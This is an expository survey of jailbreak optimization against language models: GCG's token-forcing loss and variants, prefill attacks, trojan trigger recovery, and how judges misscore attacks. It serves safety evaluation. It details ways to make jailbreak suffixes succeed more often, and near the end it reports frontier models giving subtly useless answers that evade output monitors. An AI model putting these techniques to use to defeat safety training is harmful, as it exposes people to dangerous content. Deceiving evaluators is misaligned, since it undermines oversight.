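# Fixed target strings as optimization objectives in alignment research

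## What does it mean to optimize a prompt toward a chosen string, and where is it done?

A large language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. Researchers who test the safety of these models often have an output in mind and need to find a prompt that leads to it. The output might be an agreement to help with something the developer trained the model to refuse, a malicious command that somebody may have planted in the model, or the right answer to a test question. One common method is to fix the exact wording of the output, called the target string, before the search begins, and then have a computer alter the prompt a little at a time until the model gives that string a high probability.

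The optimization targets only the exact wording of the string. Researchers nearly always use the string as a proxy for something broader, such as whether the model will help with a harmful request, contains a planted behavior, or can do a task. How good the proxy is depends partly on how the search works.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues of their own attack, gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens for the Llama models, which much of this research used. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, adding up to one, for which token comes next. To write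 a whole answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

A decoding strategy is the rule for picking each output token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has exactly one greedy completion. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) defines this token as the vocabulary entry v with the largest p(v | prompt, output so far). Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k and top-p sampling, two of the variants listed in *SafeDecoding* (2024), restrict the draw to the more likely tokens.

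Someone using a model through a chat window sees only the text it writes, but someone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can compute the exact probability of any output, even one the model would almost never write. For example, they can compare the probability of a refusal with that of an answer that begins "Sure, here is". They can also compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect an output's probability. Researchers call this access to the weights white-box access, and the search described below depends on it.

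### The token-forcing loss

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the tokens of the target string. The probability that the model produces the whole string after x is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per target token:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

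This is the token-forcing loss. It is zero if the model is certain to write the string, and it grows by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) each time the string's probability halves. The search changes x to reduce the loss while keeping the string fixed.

Each term assumes that the earlier target tokens are already in place, whether or not the model would have written them. All the terms can therefore be computed in a single pass over the prompt and the string, which explains much of the method's popularity. A more natural goal would be the verdict of a judge, a person or second model that reads the answer and decides whether it shows the behavior of interest. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain why their team, Confirm Labs, could not optimize a judge's verdict directly. A judge needs many tokens to read, and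 once the model has to generate more than one token of its own, there is no gradient back to the prompt. The verdict also stays the same for most changes to the prompt, since a new wording may bring the model closer to complying while the visible answer remains the same refusal. A fixed string avoids both problems, but it is only a proxy for the behavior of interest.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

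Gradients alone do not solve the problem, because a prompt consists of whole tokens. An image can become slightly brighter, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The most widely used solution is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They left the user's request unchanged and appended a 20-token suffix for the search to rewrite. The suffix can start as a row of exclamation marks. Each iteration has four steps.

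1. Gradient. The software represents every suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The arithmetic inside the model is smooth, so one backward pass estimates how the loss would change if any other entry in the list rose a little.
2. Candidate swaps. At each position, the search shortlists the k tokens whose gradients promise the largest fall in the loss. With k at 256, as in the paper's main comparisons, 20 positions give 5,120 possible single-token swaps, out of roughly 640,000.
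3. Exact scoring. A gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one, so the estimates are rough. The search draws a random batch from the shortlist (512 swaps in the same experiments), makes each swap in a separate copy of the prompt, and computes the true loss of every copy.
4. Best swap kept. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

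As published, the last step compares the copies only with one another, not with the prompt they came from, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next. Zou and colleagues ran 500 iterations, scoring 256,000 prompts for one suffix. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. It may not be the best one, and a search that fails might have succeeded from another starting point. Settings also matter a good deal. By tuning them, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force a string on one graphics processor from 120 seconds to 17.

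The same procedure can search for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target string, and optionally for several models, and chooses swaps by the total. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes this way on small open models and then pasted them into commercial systems whose weights they did not have. They counted a request as a success if any of their suffixes worked, and reported success on 86.6% of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Success against the commercial systems rose during the first half of the optimization and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not go back up. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to the open models. Those commercial models are long out of date, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes the method as a standard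 benchmark for the safety of language models.

Very little in GCG was new. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, had used the gradient of one-hot inputs to find single-character changes that pushed a news classifier away from the correct label, without trying every change. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched instead for one short sequence that would produce an output of their choice on any input. For the text generator GPT-2, they used about thirty texts of similar content as targets rather than one exact sentence, because a good model continues whatever the user wrote. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added a step that used the gradient to shortlist replacements and then scored each one exactly. AutoPrompt tries replacements at one position per step, whereas GCG draws them from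 all positions. For the same number of scored prompts, this small change raised the share of target strings that Zou and colleagues could make a model produce word for word from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse.

### When the lower loss belongs to the worse prompt

An invented example shows a weakness in the loss. Suppose the target string is "Sure, here is", which has four tokens (the comma counts as one), and a search has found two prompts. Prompt A gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.2 and 0.99. Prompt B gives each token a probability of 0.6.

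| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole string | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Token-forcing loss | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| Loss of the worst token alone | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Mellowmax of the four losses (ω = 1) | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Prompt A is better by the token-forcing loss. That ranking is right if the model samples from its full distribution, because A yields the string in about 19 draws out of 100 and B in about 13. Under greedy decoding, Prompt B is better. It is sure to work, since a token with probability 0.6 is always the most likely one. Prompt A gives the third token a probability of only 0.2. That token could still be the most likely if the other 0.8 is spread thinly over the vocabulary, but if the word "but" has a probability of 0.5 at that point, greedy decoding writes "Sure, but" and doesn't produce the target string.

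A low enough loss does rule this out. No factor in the product exceeds 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the whole string has a probability of at least 0.5 (a loss of at most 0.69), every token must also have at least 0.5, which makes it the most probable choice at its position unless another token ties with it at exactly 0.5. Jones and colleagues state this guarantee, and add that in practice greedy decoding often produces the string when its probability is far lower. Prompt B is an example. The guarantee also becomes very demanding for longer strings. To reach 0.5 over 16 tokens, the probabilities must average almost 0.96, whereas 16 tokens at 0.6 each have a joint probability of about 0.0003 and greedy decoding still produces them every time.

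What matters under greedy decoding, then, is the weakest token. Straznickas and colleagues started from the idea of minimizing the largest of the individual losses, −log p, and ignoring the rest. A plain maximum is an awkward thing to optimize, since it registers no progress at all on any token but the worst. They replaced it with mellowmax, a softened maximum that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed for a different purpose, the choice of actions by a learning agent. For n losses x₁, …, xₙ it is

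mm(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/ω) · log[(e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ)) / n]

The parameter ω controls how soft the maximum is. As ω approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks prompts for a given string just as the token-forcing loss does. As ω grows very large, it gives the maximum. Asadi and Littman also show that the result responds to each input x in proportion to e^(ωx). When ω is 1, the third token of Prompt A receives about 62% of the weight, compared with 25% in an ordinary average, which is already enough to rank Prompt B first.

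In the LessWrong discussion of *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the Confirm Labs team reported a quick test of mellowmax with 80 target strings, four starting points each and a limit of 50 iterations. Basic GCG forced the target string in fewer than one run in eight, and GCG with mellowmax did so in more than one in five. The team cautioned that the organizers had trained the contest's models to resist GCG when it used the ordinary loss, so any unusual objective might have had an advantage. They recalled a similar improvement on a Llama-2 model without that training, but gave no figures. *nanoGCG*, an open-source version of GCG from the AI security company Gray Swan, now includes mellowmax as an option.

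*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a later paper from the same team, uses a blunter method. It clamps each token's loss to a minimum of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, so the search gains nothing by pushing a token's probability above 0.6. The clamped losses add up to 3.14 for Prompt A and 2.04 for Prompt B.

Lopsided probabilities like those of Prompt A seem to occur in practice. *Don't Say No* (2024) attributes many failures of GCG to what it calls token shift, in which the loss is disproportionately large on the first tokens even though the average is low. Its evidence is a pilot experiment that sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step run. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful by some stated check. This result is consistent with token shift but does not establish it, because a suffix can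 also fail when the model produces the target opening exactly and then refuses a sentence later.

### Four uses

Two tasks in the 2023 contest were to elicit forbidden answers from a safety-trained model and to recover inputs that trigger planted behavior. Straznickas and colleagues point out that both are the same problem of finding prompts whose greedy completion falls inside a given set of acceptable outputs. That set contains a single string for a planted command, but for a harmful request it contains every answer that would do the harm, so someone has to pick one string to represent them all.

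AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built to test GCG, has a part for each situation. Its harmful strings are 500 short pieces of toxic or dangerous text, from 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average. The attacker controls the whole user prompt and succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string, so the objective and the measure of success are nearly the same. Its harmful behaviors are 500 instructions, such as requests for help with a crime, and the attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. An uncensored language model wrote most of both sets from examples the researchers wrote by hand.

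The search still needs a target string for the behaviors. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer but decided against it, since a request has many possible answers, the chosen one may be unlikely for the model, and it would be useless for any other request. Targeting only the first word, "Sure", is too unspecific, because a suffix could make that word likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They settled on an affirmative prefix that agrees to the request and repeats it, in the form "Sure, here is" followed by a description of the requested content. They expected that a model would go on to provide that content if this was its most likely opening.

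Success on the behaviors therefore requires a separate check. Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgment of whether an answer was a real attempt, but others copied a cruder check from them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This check can count nonsense as a success and reject a fully compliant answer because it contains the word "illegal". Scores on the harmful strings and the harmful behaviors can differ widely. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt forced only 25% of the strings but scored 95% on individual behaviors. The target strings also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the success criterion alone.

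In the second use, the string is a payload. A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior planted in a model that appears only in response to a certain input, the trigger; the payload is the output that the trigger produces. The contest gave its entrants the full list of payloads, but an investigator with a suspect model would normally have to guess them. The procedure in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) takes a candidate response and a maximum trigger length, and returns a ranked list of suspected triggers. It excludes words ordinarily associated with the response, since those would raise the response's probability in a clean model too. If the best sequences score unusually high compared with those for other responses, the procedure reports a backdoor.

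AutoPrompt belongs to a third use, capability elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. Shin and colleagues worked with models that fill in a blank, and their targets were words representing the correct label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Optimized prompts raised BERT's accuracy on this task from 63.2% with a handwritten prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. They regard prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might exist. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, replaces real tokens with free vectors at the model's input and optimizes them toward a whole dataset of correct outputs. The minimum number of vectors needed to bring the loss below a set threshold measures how hard the ability is to elicit. On the task of repeating a single token, a model with 70 million parameters had a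 loss of 19.1 with no optimized vectors, 1.81 with one and 0.0004 with four. These vectors usually don't correspond to actual words, so the results show what the model can do, not what a user could type.

The fourth use is behavior search, in which an auditor starts with an output and looks for what could lead to it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) define the strict version, string elicitation, as finding a prompt x that maximizes p(y | x) for a given string y. They train a second model to write such prompts, so they don't need a new search for every string. In their harmless example, the string is "over the lazy dog". Both "The quick brown fox jumps" and an instruction to repeat the string make it very likely. The two prompts score about equally well, but the auditor learns very different amounts about the model from them,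 so Li and colleagues add terms to the objective that reward variety and natural wording. Jones and colleagues treat an exact string as one of several possible objectives for an audit.

| Use | What the string is | Who chooses it | What researchers take success to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak testing | An affirmative prefix such as "Sure, here is", or the full text of a harmful statement | The tester, often by fitting a template to the request | The model's safety training fails on that request |
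| Trojan recovery | The payload | Whoever planted the trojan; the investigator knows it or guesses it | The input is the planted trigger, or at least the model contains a trojan |
| Capability elicitation | The correct answer to a task | The author of the task or dataset | The model already had the knowledge or ability |
| Behavior search | Any output that the auditor wants to trace back to an input | The auditor, or a random draw from a collection of texts | Some input leads the model to that output, ideally one that a user might write |

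## Does a model that has been made to say "Sure, here is" go on to comply?

Zou and colleagues use affirmative prefixes because they expect a model that opens by agreeing to go on to provide the requested content. GCG never computes the probability that it will.

### What the loss leaves out

Let x be the prompt, as before, and let y now stand for a complete response. Call S the set of all responses that a judge would count as complying with the request. A tester wants some member of S to be likely and does not care which, so the ideal loss is

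G(x) = −log Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in S

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call this the oracle objective. It is impractical to compute, because S contains a vast number of differently worded answers. The token-forcing loss for a target string t has the same form but a different set:

L(x) = −log Σ p(y | x), summed over every y that begins with t

Some responses belong to both sets: they begin with t and they comply. But the second sum also includes responses that begin with t and then refuse, stop or change the subject, and the search can lower L by making those more likely. An objective is misspecified if a search can meet it fully without producing the behavior it stands for. The probability that matters here is a product:

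P(opens with t and complies) = P(opens with t) × P(complies, given that it opened with t)

L depends only on the first factor. In the following invented example, the search would choose the wrong prompt.

| | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer opens with "Sure, here is" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Token-forcing loss | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Share of those answers that go on to comply | 0.10 | 0.50 |
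| Probability of an answer that opens this way and complies | 0.06 | 0.15 |

More optimization would not rescue Prompt C. If the search raised its opening to certainty and the share of complying answers stayed at a tenth, the attack would succeed 10% of the time, which is still worse than Prompt D. (The example ignores answers that comply after some other opening. They would count toward G but not toward L.)

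A case close to Prompt C has occurred in practice. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. The model produced the opening but then completed the answer harmlessly, in a tone they describe as almost mocking.

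Researchers who attack image classifiers had already met this problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. Nearly all the defenses had come with a test against attacks designed for them specifically, and Tramèr and colleagues still got around every one. Part of their explanation is that some of the original tests used a poor loss. A loss can be hard to optimize, which a better search might fix. It can also be a bad proxy for success, and then even an all-powerful optimizer that finds the best possible value may return an attack that fails. They discuss this second problem in connection with five of the thirteen defenses. The remedy they recommend is a consistent loss, one for which "higher loss values result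 in strictly stronger attacks". (Their attacks maximize the loss, whereas GCG minimizes it.)

Geisler and colleagues conclude that the affirmative prefix fails this criterion, because a lower loss does not necessarily mean a more successful attack. Prompt C has a lower loss than Prompt D but is the weaker attack. A tester could run a strong search, watch the loss fall, see no harmful answers and mistakenly conclude that the model is safe. Geisler and colleagues warn that such a test could grossly overestimate robustness, and propose that the search maximize a judge's expected score instead.

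### What 800 attacks produced

How much this matters depends on how often models agree to a request but then don't comply. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual "Sure, here is" targets on four open chat models (Meta's Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and Google's Gemma-2). They used 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench and labeled all the responses by hand.

Their standard for success was stricter than the absence of a refusal. The response had to be affirmative, complete and faithful, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three kinds:

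- In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start.
- An incomplete answer gives the agreeable opening and then ends, or follows it with a disclaimer and a refusal.
- An unfaithful answer goes on at length but doesn't provide what the user asked for. One model treated a violent request containing the verb "plant" as a question about gardening, with advice on choosing seeds and watering them. Another answer moved the request into the plot of a video game.

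About 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models, but the kinds of failure differed a lot between models. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, gave unfaithful answers 24% of the time, and never gave an incomplete one. Gemma-2 rarely refused outright, and nearly all its failures were incomplete or unfaithful answers.

So the same failure rate can have two different causes. A direct refusal means that the search did not make the opening likely enough, and a stronger search might. An incomplete or unfaithful answer usually means that the search succeeded but the objective was wrong. Zhu and colleagues' later experiments, scored with their own judge model, allow a rough check of this. They ran GCG with a 20-token suffix and with a 40-token suffix, which generally reached a lower loss. In a third setting, they removed the request from the prompt and used the search to choose all 40 tokens,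 but the target string still described the requested content.

| Model | Success, 20-token suffix | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Success, 40-token suffix | Success, whole prompt optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 47.0% |
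| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 9.5% | 7.4% |

(The three failure columns refer to the 20-token suffix.)

The longer suffix doubled the success rate on Llama-2, where refusals had been the main obstacle, but made little difference on the three newer models. Gemma-2 is the clearest case of misspecification. When the search could change the whole prompt, Gemma-2 refused directly in only 0.7% of attacks, but 81.9% of its answers were unfaithful and the success rate fell to 7.4%.

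Llama-3.1 fits the pattern less well. Its success rate rose from 16.5% to 47.0% once the prompt no longer contained the original request, even though the kind of target string stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that the second factor in the product, the chance of complying after the opening, depends on the prompt as well as the model. Some prompts that produce "Sure, here is" make the model much more likely to go on to comply than others do. The token-forcing loss does not measure this difference, so finding a good prompt is partly luck.

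The hand-labeled attacks support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues grouped them by final loss and found that as the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common. The overall failure rate stayed above 80% even among the attacks with the lowest loss. Token shift cannot explain these failures, since the model did produce the opening.

The study tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and it used few requests, all from the most harmful end of one benchmark. More attempts would have counted as successes under a more lenient standard.

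### Writing the opening into the answer

Prefilling removes the need for a search. Anyone who runs an open model can write the first tokens of its answer and have the model continue from there. The opening is then certain to appear, as it would be at a loss of zero, which GCG rarely reaches. Only the second factor remains, so a failure to comply can't be blamed on an incomplete search.

Zhu and colleagues prefilled the answers of the same four models with the standard target strings. This ruled out direct refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained frequent. Prefilling omits the optimized suffix, so it only approximates a perfect attack. The approximation seems reasonable, since success after prefilling correlated with the success of optimized prompts across the four models and 50 requests. Zhu and colleagues rely on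 that correlation to choose better target strings.

Straznickas and colleagues at Confirm Labs had seen the same behavior a year earlier in the trojan detection contest. They forced a safety-trained Llama-2 to agree to a harmful request, and in one example it agreed cheerfully, said it was just kidding and refused. Forcing it to begin the task itself often didn't help either, because it could stop after a few words and say that it could not go on. The team was surprised by how often the model went back to refusing, but they give only examples, not a rate. Their Llama-2 seems to have done so more readily than the one in the 800 attacks, which never gave an incomplete answer. The contest required a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that told the model to be safe, which may explain some of the difference.

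Compliance is more likely in newer measurements, but still far from certain. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested six recent open models on 179 harmful requests, with five variants of each kind of opening. They counted a request as a success if any of the five led to an answer that two judge models both rated as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. General affirmations succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, and affirmations that named the request on 47.1%. GCG's usual target strings also name the request. Because each kind of opening got five tries per request, the average success rate for a single opening must be lower.

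### Training models to recover

Zhu and colleagues suspect that newer models agree and then back out because developers trained them on the opening "Sure, here is", either to avoid it or to correct course after it. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess, but researchers have since developed such training. The defense in *INSEP* (2026) includes a training term that pairs harmful prompts with the beginnings of compliant answers and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *INSEP* draws these openings at random from a pool of 86, which includes "Sure, here is", and tests the trained model on openings from outside the pool. A model with this training may well back out after the standard target string, and a GCG test that uses the string would then mostly measure how well the training worked on that phrase.

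Such training can have a large effect. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful responses to 96.1% of 384 prefilled AdvBench requests before the training and 16.4% after it. Before the training, 145 of the answers contained explicit safety reasoning, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content. In another comparison in the same paper, prefilling still succeeded 44.5% of the time against the method, so the first result may not be typical.

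Longer openings also make recovery harder. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used the first part of each of its long answers as the opening for other models. With 25-token openings, models that had refused almost every AdvBench request refused fewer than 10%. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues regard as strongly trained to refuse mid-answer, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma-2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, while a version with extra training in mid-answer refusal refused between 47% and 61%.

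This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 800 attacks, in which Gemma-2 almost never complied after agreeing, because the openings in the two studies are very different. A model that has only said "Sure, here is" and restated the request can still give a harmless answer, while 500 tokens of harmful instructions already contain much of the harmful content. The measures differ too. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have counted an answer that switched to gardening advice as a failure to refuse.

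The paper's own defense needs no retraining. Every so often during the answer, the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, lets the model write a few more tokens, and stops the answer if they contain a refusal. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A defense that acts only later in the answer doesn't change the probability of the opening, so two systems can have the same token-forcing loss on every prompt and still differ almost completely in whether they go on to comply.

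### How judges hid the failures

Published success rates were often too high because automatic judges scored many failed attacks as successes. Zhu and colleagues compared their hand labels with the verdicts of three widely used judges, from the benchmarks HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. On Gemma-2, the true success rate was about 10%, while the judges' highest estimate was nearly 40%. StrongREJECT's judge came closest to the hand labels overall.

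The judges never mistook a direct refusal for a success. Most of their errors were on incomplete and unfaithful answers, and all three marked the gardening answer as harmful. The HarmBench judge agreed with the hand labels on 93.5% of Llama-2's responses but only 76.0% of Gemma-2's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with older models, whose answers were nearly always plain refusals or plainly harmful. As GCG lowers the loss, it turns refusals, which judges score correctly, into half-hearted agreement, which they often score wrongly, so the attack appears to improve.

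The crude check for refusal phrases inflates results even more. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored GCG attacks on AdvBench with both a phrase check and GPT-4o as a judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the phrase check gave a success rate of 93.3% and GPT-4o gave 62.6%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. GPT-4o's verdicts are not hand labels, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the ones it gave.

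Judges can also miss harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses that people had labeled for HarmBench. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose chat models with a short grading instruction were right about 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the instruction, so better wording might have helped.

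Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This works only if the precision was measured on similar responses. If a judge's verdicts give a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 10%, its precision is at most 25%. Multiplying the 40% by the 83.5% precision from HarmBench's data would give 33%, still more than three times the true rate.

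Judges look less reliable when compared with the largest set of human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 labels for attacks on four open models using five methods, including GCG. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, several judges did little better than chance, and HarmBench's classifier fell as low as 45% accuracy for one model. The cases were deliberately hard, because the team labeled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. The results suggest that a positive verdict on an attacked model is weak evidence, though they don't mean that judges are guessing on ordinary transcripts. The team also found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the responses as several attacks were optimized, which agrees with the finding that a lower token-forcing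 loss does not make attacks more successful.

Even careful human labels depend on what counts as complying. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for an intention to comply and would count malicious code as harmful even if it could not run, whereas Zhu and colleagues required a realistic answer. The difference matters more as models improve. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are useless because of subtle errors, and that more capable models do this more convincingly. Such an answer can open with "Sure, here is" and stay on topic to the end without helping the user. These answers got past every output-only monitor they tested, although simple classifiers on the models' internal activations could detect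 them reliably.

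## Which harmful answers does a fixed opening fail to find?

A model can comply with a harmful request without writing the target string, and the token-forcing loss does not count such answers. Suppose that with one prompt, a model complies nine times out of ten, beginning its answer with "Here is", and gives "Sure, here is" a probability of one in ten thousand. The loss is about 9.2. With another prompt, the model gives "Sure, here is" a probability of one in a hundred and otherwise refuses. The loss is about 4.6, so GCG would keep the second prompt and discard the first, even though the first produces harmful answers far more often.

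An objective is overconstrained if it rejects outputs that show the behavior but are worded differently from the target. Zhu and colleagues apply the term to the standard affirmative prefixes, which they also consider misspecified. The same loss can have both faults, rewarding "Sure, here is" even when a refusal follows and giving no credit to compliant answers that open any other way.

### "Here" instead of "Sure"

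Llama-3 rarely begins an answer with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". Zhu and colleagues shortened the target strings so that they began with "Here is", and ran GCG on Llama-3 again. The final losses were lower, while the success rates stayed the same or rose slightly. Some of the drop in loss may come from the shorter strings, since every target token adds a term to the sum.

The small rise in success makes sense because an easier target string helps mainly where the model would otherwise have refused outright. It does little to reduce the incomplete and unfaithful answers that were also common on Llama-3.

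*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) claims that safety-trained models in general give openings like "Sure, here is" a low probability. That probability varies by model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) ran GCG with the target "Sure, here is" and the same settings on two open models, producing 200 suffixes for each. The average final loss was 0.053 on Mistral-7B and 1.668 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the comparison used only one target string, it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of stronger safety training.

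### Two constraints that an attack doesn't need

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, divide the problem into two parts. One of these, the response pattern constraint, is the gap between the loss on the target string and the loss on the opening the model would write if it complied. A model might naturally begin with a title or go straight to the first step, in which case the search must find tokens that change the model's style as well as get past its safety training.

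The token tail constraint comes from scoring every token of the target equally. The tokens after the first few often affect only formatting. When the researchers asked for an opening followed by a line break and "Step 1:", Llama-2 wrote it that way, Yi-1.5-9B added a blank line, and Llama-3 and Gemma added a blank line and bold type. The loss penalizes the bold type even though it doesn't change how harmful the answer is.

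The attack removes the first constraint by adding an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to start with the target string. It removes the second by computing the loss on only the first two target tokens. It also places the optimized text before the request, because two tokens were not enough when that text came after.

To test this, they optimized a single 100-token text on 20 requests from HarmBench, applied it to 200 requests, and had HarmBench's classifier judge the answers. They ran each version three times, then tried the same texts on seven other models. The ordinary GCG attack in the comparison already used "Here is" as the opening for Llama-3.

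| Objective | Success on Llama-3 8B | Average transfer from Llama-3 | Success on Llama-2 7B | Average transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 31.5% (± 27.6) | 18.4% | 50.8% (± 14.7) | 20.5% |
| Only the tail constraint removed | 25.8% (± 19.6) | 14.1% | 20.7% (± 7.6) | 18.6% |
| Only the pattern constraint removed | 51.0% (± 25.3) | 44.8% | 81.7% (± 1.2) | 49.3% |
| Both removed | 85.2% (± 0.3) | 50.3% | 77.8% (± 1.5) | 49.9% |

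(The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs, in percentage points.)

The first three results on Llama-3 vary so much between runs that their order means little. The transfer results are more consistent. Removing the pattern constraint accounts for most of the gain from either source model, and removing the tail constraint alone doesn't help. Once the pattern constraint is gone, the effect of the tail constraint seems to depend on the model. It made a large difference on Llama-3 and none on Llama-2. The size of the effect on Llama-3 is uncertain, because in another series of runs, scoring the whole target instead of two tokens lowered success only from 85.2% to 71.8%, compared with 51.0% in the table.

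Transfer to better-defended models also remained weak. The texts optimized on Llama-3 without either constraint succeeded on about 88% of requests to Qwen2 and Vicuna, but on only 13.5% of requests to GPT-4 and 10.7% to Gemma.

These results don't cleanly test overconstraint, because removing the pattern constraint means adding an instruction to the prompt. The search still targets one opening, and the instruction asks for that opening, which makes it natural. Telling a model how to begin its answer is also a simple handwritten attack, so the 85.2% measures the combined effect of the instruction and the optimized text. It doesn't show whether a suffix can break a model given only the plain request.

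In sample answers from Yang and colleagues' paper, Llama-2 and Qwen2 were given an ordinary GCG text optimized on Llama-3. Both answered a harmful request with a titled guide, and neither used the target opening. Yang and colleagues regard this as a lack of control over the attack. It also means that prompts that score badly on the target string can still produce harmful answers.

### Safety training that reaches only the first tokens

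The opening of an answer matters because safety training may change little else. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, by starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. A model that has learned only to begin with a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training.

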